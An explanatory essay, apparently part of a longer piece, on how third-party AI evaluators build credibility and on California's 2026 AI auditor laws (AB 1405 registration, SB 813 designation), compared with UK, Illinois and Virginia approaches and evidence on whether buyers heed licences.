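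SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, may be the next evaluator to gain broader access. For a trial review published in July, it received Anthropic's unredacted risk report, 110 pages of extra material, and answers to more than 70 questions over two months. It is now reviewing the chemical and biological section of the August report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access afterwards. A specialist can therefore start with one section of a report, without matching METR's range.

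This ladder is weakest at the bottom, where the company chooses which reports become public. If a newcomer writes ten reports, four of them critical, and the company approves all the favourable ones but only half the critical ones, the public will see eight reports, two of them critical. The newcomer will look friendlier to the company than they are, and readers can't distinguish them from an evaluator who really is too friendly. Newcomers should at least insist on the right to say how many of their reports the company has blocked.

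Evaluators can start testing models without anyone's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out without their developers' involvement. Anyone can do the same with a released model and publish the full evidence, though such tests can't show what happens inside a company.

A newcomer can also enter the market by working with an established group. METR's red-team exercise at OpenAI paired one of its employees with someone from Redwood Research, a smaller safety organisation. Through such joint work, METR could lend its reputation to a newcomer, as agencies did on oDesk, and it would see the newcomer's work more closely than most clients could.

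A newcomer could also reanalyse a published evaluation. Finding a serious mistake in one of METR's reports would be better evidence of skill than a dozen satisfied clients, and would help everyone who relies on METR. This is easier when established evaluators publish more of their work. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code, so a newcomer could question the reasoning but would have to rebuild the analysis to check it.

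## Registering AI auditors: the California laws of 2026

Most testers will never have a public record like METR's, so clients need another way to find out who they are and who could punish them for bad work. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for them. Under SB 813, the state decides which auditors deserve a higher title, "independent verification organization".

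### Which jobs the laws cover

AB 1405 requires registration only for a "covered AI audit", a term SB 813 also uses. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Most of the AI security jobs described so far probably fall outside this definition.

| Job | Covered audit? |
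|---|---|
| Red teaming a support chatbot to prevent false refunds | Probably not |
| A bug bounty for jailbreaks | Probably not |
| A SOC 2 report for business customers | Usually not |
| Measuring a new frontier model's abilities | Probably not |
| Checking that a frontier developer follows the safety framework California makes it publish | Probably |
| Checking that a companion chatbot's protections for children meet California law | Probably |

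The law doesn't define "audit", so it is unclear which services it covers. California requires businesses to protect personal information with reasonable security, so a report on whether a chatbot leaks customers' files could count as a covered audit if the client wants it as proof of compliance. The same work sold as "security testing" probably wouldn't count. The state can settle such cases by regulation.

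Buyers may well misread the law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supported both laws, describes the ban on unregistered auditors as applying to any AI audit. A company that believed this might reject a good red teamer for lacking a registration number that the job doesn't require.

The next day, Newsom created a use for the register by signing a law on companion chatbots. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must undergo independent child safety audits, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The law defines these audits in almost the same words that AB 1405 uses for covered audits.

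Even so, chatbot auditors may be able to avoid registering. AB 1405 must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" any audit required by another law that takes effect first, and the main child safety duties begin in July 2027, eighteen months before registration becomes compulsory. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that in 2025 this clause was an exemption with its own expiry date. The enacted version has no expiry date, so a chatbot auditor could argue that it never has to register, though legislators probably didn't intend that.

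### What buyers will find in the register

California's Government Operations Agency must open the register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. If the agency waits until then to open the register, auditors will have no time to register before the ban starts.

Each auditor pays an annual fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and receives a number to display on advertisements for covered audits. A buyer who looks up the number will find:

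- the auditor's business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- its certifications and accreditations
- a description of its services, of up to 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, with any trade secrets removed

The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. In 2025 the bill's author agreed to also require enough detail for an outsider to judge whether audits followed recognised standards, along with documents supporting the auditor's claims. Under the enacted law, an auditor who advertises a 90% detection rate only has to describe where the figure comes from. That description is still useful, because a detection rate means little to a buyer who doesn't know which test produced it.

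The law doesn't require the register to show ratings, test scores or the number of audits a firm has done. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency must keep the reports for ten years after the auditor leaves the register, but it doesn't have to publish them. Buyers may be unable to tell an auditor with many complaints from one with none. Publishing every complaint would let competitors smear each other, but the agency could publish the ones it confirms. It could also list the auditors it has removed, since otherwise buyers can't distinguish them from firms that never registered.

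The complaints system may work best when audit firms' own employees use it. Clients rarely notice skipped work, but an auditor's colleagues often do, and AB 1405 forbids firms from silencing or punishing employees who report violations. If five employees know that their firm skipped its tests, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. In the first section's example, honest work became profitable once the chance of discovery reached 40%, so a 41% chance could be enough if a report reliably led to the firm losing its business. Freelancers who work alone have no colleagues who could report them.

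AB 1405 also improves the audit report, which the auditor must give to the client. The report must state the audit's scope and results, anything within that scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access. A clean report is much less misleading if it states that the auditor never saw the refund tool. The auditor must keep the evidence behind the results for at least ten years, so an investigator could check the auditor's work long after a breach.

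### Independence rules with the same paymaster

Registered auditors may not accept a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't audit a system or control they helped design. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the client, had an important role in the audited work during the past 12 months.

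Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. The 2025 version would have banned them from joining the client for a year after the audit. Auditors can now begin negotiating as soon as the audit ends, so one who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient.

Under AB 1405, a reasonable fee doesn't count as a conflict of interest, so the company under audit can still choose and pay its auditor. Rules and the threat of removal didn't achieve much under that arrangement in Gujarat, and AB 1405 has no equivalent of the back-checks used in the reform there. The agency may investigate complaints but doesn't have to, and it must let auditors correct or contest a violation before removing them.

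The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they comply with their own professional standards. When the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but it relies on the same professional system that oversees SOC 2 reports, and an accountant can be independent without knowing how to test a chatbot by attacking it.

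### A higher title under SB 813

By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts and how they manage conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a false statement in an audit report or a lapse in the organisation's own cybersecurity.

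These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but no payment may depend on the results. This stops a developer from offering $50,000 for a favourable report and nothing for a critical one. A critical report can still lose the auditor future work. For example, if an auditor earns a profit of $30,000 on each annual audit, and clients return after 90% of favourable reports but only 50% of critical ones, a critical report reduces its expected profit next year by $12,000.

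The ban also seems to cover payments that would encourage careful work, such as bounties for confirmed flaws and perhaps bonuses for finding planted ones. The agency could allow the bonuses by separating an auditor's score on planted flaws from its assessment of the client.

No company has to hire one of these organisations. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to, because courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless somebody proved otherwise. In the enacted version, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This makes the title less valuable to developers, including those who would have looked for the most lenient certifier to gain protection from lawsuits.

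Once designated, an organisation must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The organisation can redact trade secrets and security details but must normally describe and justify what it removed.

### Registered, independent or competent?

A buyer who sees "California registered AI auditor" on a firm's website might infer that the firm exists and the state can sanction it, that it is independent of its clients, or that it is good at finding flaws. The two laws support these inferences to different degrees.

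| Inference | AB 1405 registration | SB 813 designation |
|---|---|---|
| The firm exists and the state can sanction it | Well supported, by contact details and the power of removal | Well supported, by an application and the power to end the designation |
| It is independent | Partly supported, by rules that depend largely on complaints | Better supported, by a review of conflicts and a ban on fees tied to results |
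| It is competent | Barely supported, since the firm must use competent staff but takes no exam | Depends on criteria the state hasn't written yet |

Every firm that can legally sell covered audits will be registered, whether it is good or bad. Registration therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 among the firms a buyer may hire, so it can't help the buyer choose between them.

Firms that don't sell covered audits may register too, because the law defines an AI auditor as anyone who assesses AI systems on behalf of others. The seller of a $100 chatbot scan could advertise a state registration number. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but the law doesn't require that statement in advertisements, where buyers are more likely to need it.

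SB 813 could provide much stronger evidence. If the agency judges applicants mostly on paperwork, perhaps 90% of good ones and 60% of weak ones would qualify. Designation would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the chance that an auditor is good from 50% to 60%. The agency could instead use the 19-flaw exam described earlier, which 93% of strong testers and 8% of weak ones would pass. Designation would then have a likelihood ratio of about 12 and raise the chance from 50% to 92%. The law lets the agency decide what applicants must submit, so the agency could probably require such an exam.

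A demanding exam would also help newcomers, who could qualify without a list of past clients. If the agency interprets "demonstrated expertise" as years of experience, the title will go to firms with established reputations, and buyers will learn little they didn't already know.

### Did California move too early?

The strongest opposition came from the companies that would have to pay for audits. In 2025 a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field lacked qualified auditors and agreed standards. It warned that audits would create "a false sense of security". It also called the bill's definition of an audit circular because the bill covered audits required by state law, and the coalition said state law required none.

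The legislature has largely answered the second objection by changing the definition and requiring audits of companion chatbots. The objection about standards remains strong. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If none are available for a customer-support agent with access to payments, an auditor can use almost any method and still comply with that rule.

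The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter in which the coalition asked for professional standards, certified expertise and "reputational and legal consequences" for bad auditors. The register provides some of the legal consequences but fewer of the reputational ones, because the state doesn't have to publish complaints.

Supporters saw the register partly as a directory. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which argued that a single list of auditors' qualifications would help businesses that had never bought an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to CIO Dive, and called the laws a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. This defence seems fair, and a register would also give the state auditors' procedures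 to consult when writing standards. The Chamber is right, though, that the register could do harm if buyers mistake a registration number for a mark of quality and skip their own checks.

When Newsom signed the laws, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, also objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Auditors who had to satisfy a different checklist in every state would spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on testing. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits prepared for similar requirements. OpenAI supported both California laws but asked Congress for national rules.

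Opponents did change SB 813. In July 2026 the bill still called for a seven-member commission to write safety standards, and the Chamber objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The enacted law drops the commission and requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers understand the systems, but they will also help choose the criteria for the people who assess their employers.

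The UK chose to build a profession of AI auditors first, with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills an auditor needs, which could later support certification of individuals. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also considered certifying audit processes and accrediting the firms that do the work. It judged that the field was too immature to certify firms, because the standards for assessing them were still developing.

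The UK government estimated that 524 firms already sold AI assurance in the country, employing about 12,600 people and adding roughly £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in it. There were many sellers, so the Chamber coalition's phrase "virtually non-existent" is a better description of the field's standards than of its size.

The British order makes more sense if buyers treat any official list as a recommendation, because the state won't have to endorse firms it can't judge. If the immediate problem is sellers who disappear after a bad job, California's order is better. The UK approach also addresses competence more directly, since a skills framework could, for example, require people who audit AI agents to know how to test the agents' tools. But a framework without an exam relies on people to describe their own skills honestly, much as a freelance profile does.

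### Illinois, Virginia and the order of events

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Under its SB 315, signed in July 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit each year from 2028. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, how the auditor reached its conclusions and what conflicts of interest its staff had. Developers must publish a summary of the findings, so outsiders will have some information about the audit itself, in addition to information about the auditor.

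Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027. A licence could require an exam, which California's registration does not.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Virginia may consider a licensing bill |
| July 2027 | California's main child safety duties for companion chatbots begin |
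| January 1, 2028 | California's criteria for verification organisations are due |
| 2028 | Illinois's yearly audits begin |
| January 1, 2029 | Registration becomes compulsory for covered audits in California |

Illinois developers will therefore be choosing auditors before California's register has to open. The Illinois law requires those auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but few exist for frontier AI. California's criteria could supply some of them if the agency meets its deadline. Companies that signed the White House accord could also use the criteria to decide who qualifies as an outside assessor, a term the accord doesn't define.

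### Do buyers pay attention to licences?

Homeowners seem to pay very little attention to professional licences. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a large online platform where customers hire people such as plumbers and electricians. The platform displayed a professional's licence only after verifying it, which took time, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after it appeared. Displaying the licence made little difference to whether customers hired the professional, but reviews and prices mattered a great deal. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of customers named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a provider.

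The study also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or customers being more likely to use the platform again. This is weaker evidence against licensing than it seems, because customers can't judge every kind of quality. They can't tell whether the wiring behind a wall is safe, for example, so licensing could prevent fires without improving reviews. In AI security, customer satisfaction is an even poorer guide to quality.

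Corporate buyers differ from homeowners. For a covered audit in California, they will have to use a registered firm whether or not they care about registration. For other work, a purchasing department may insist on credentials to help justify its choice if something goes wrong. Homeowners could read plenty of reviews, while a company looking for an AI red teamer may find none and so give more weight to a registration number.

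So corporate buyers may well pay more attention to a licence than homeowners did, which would be welcome if the licence measured skill. But the law sets no exam to keep out weak testers, so they will register as readily as good ones if large companies start demanding a California registration number from every AI tester.
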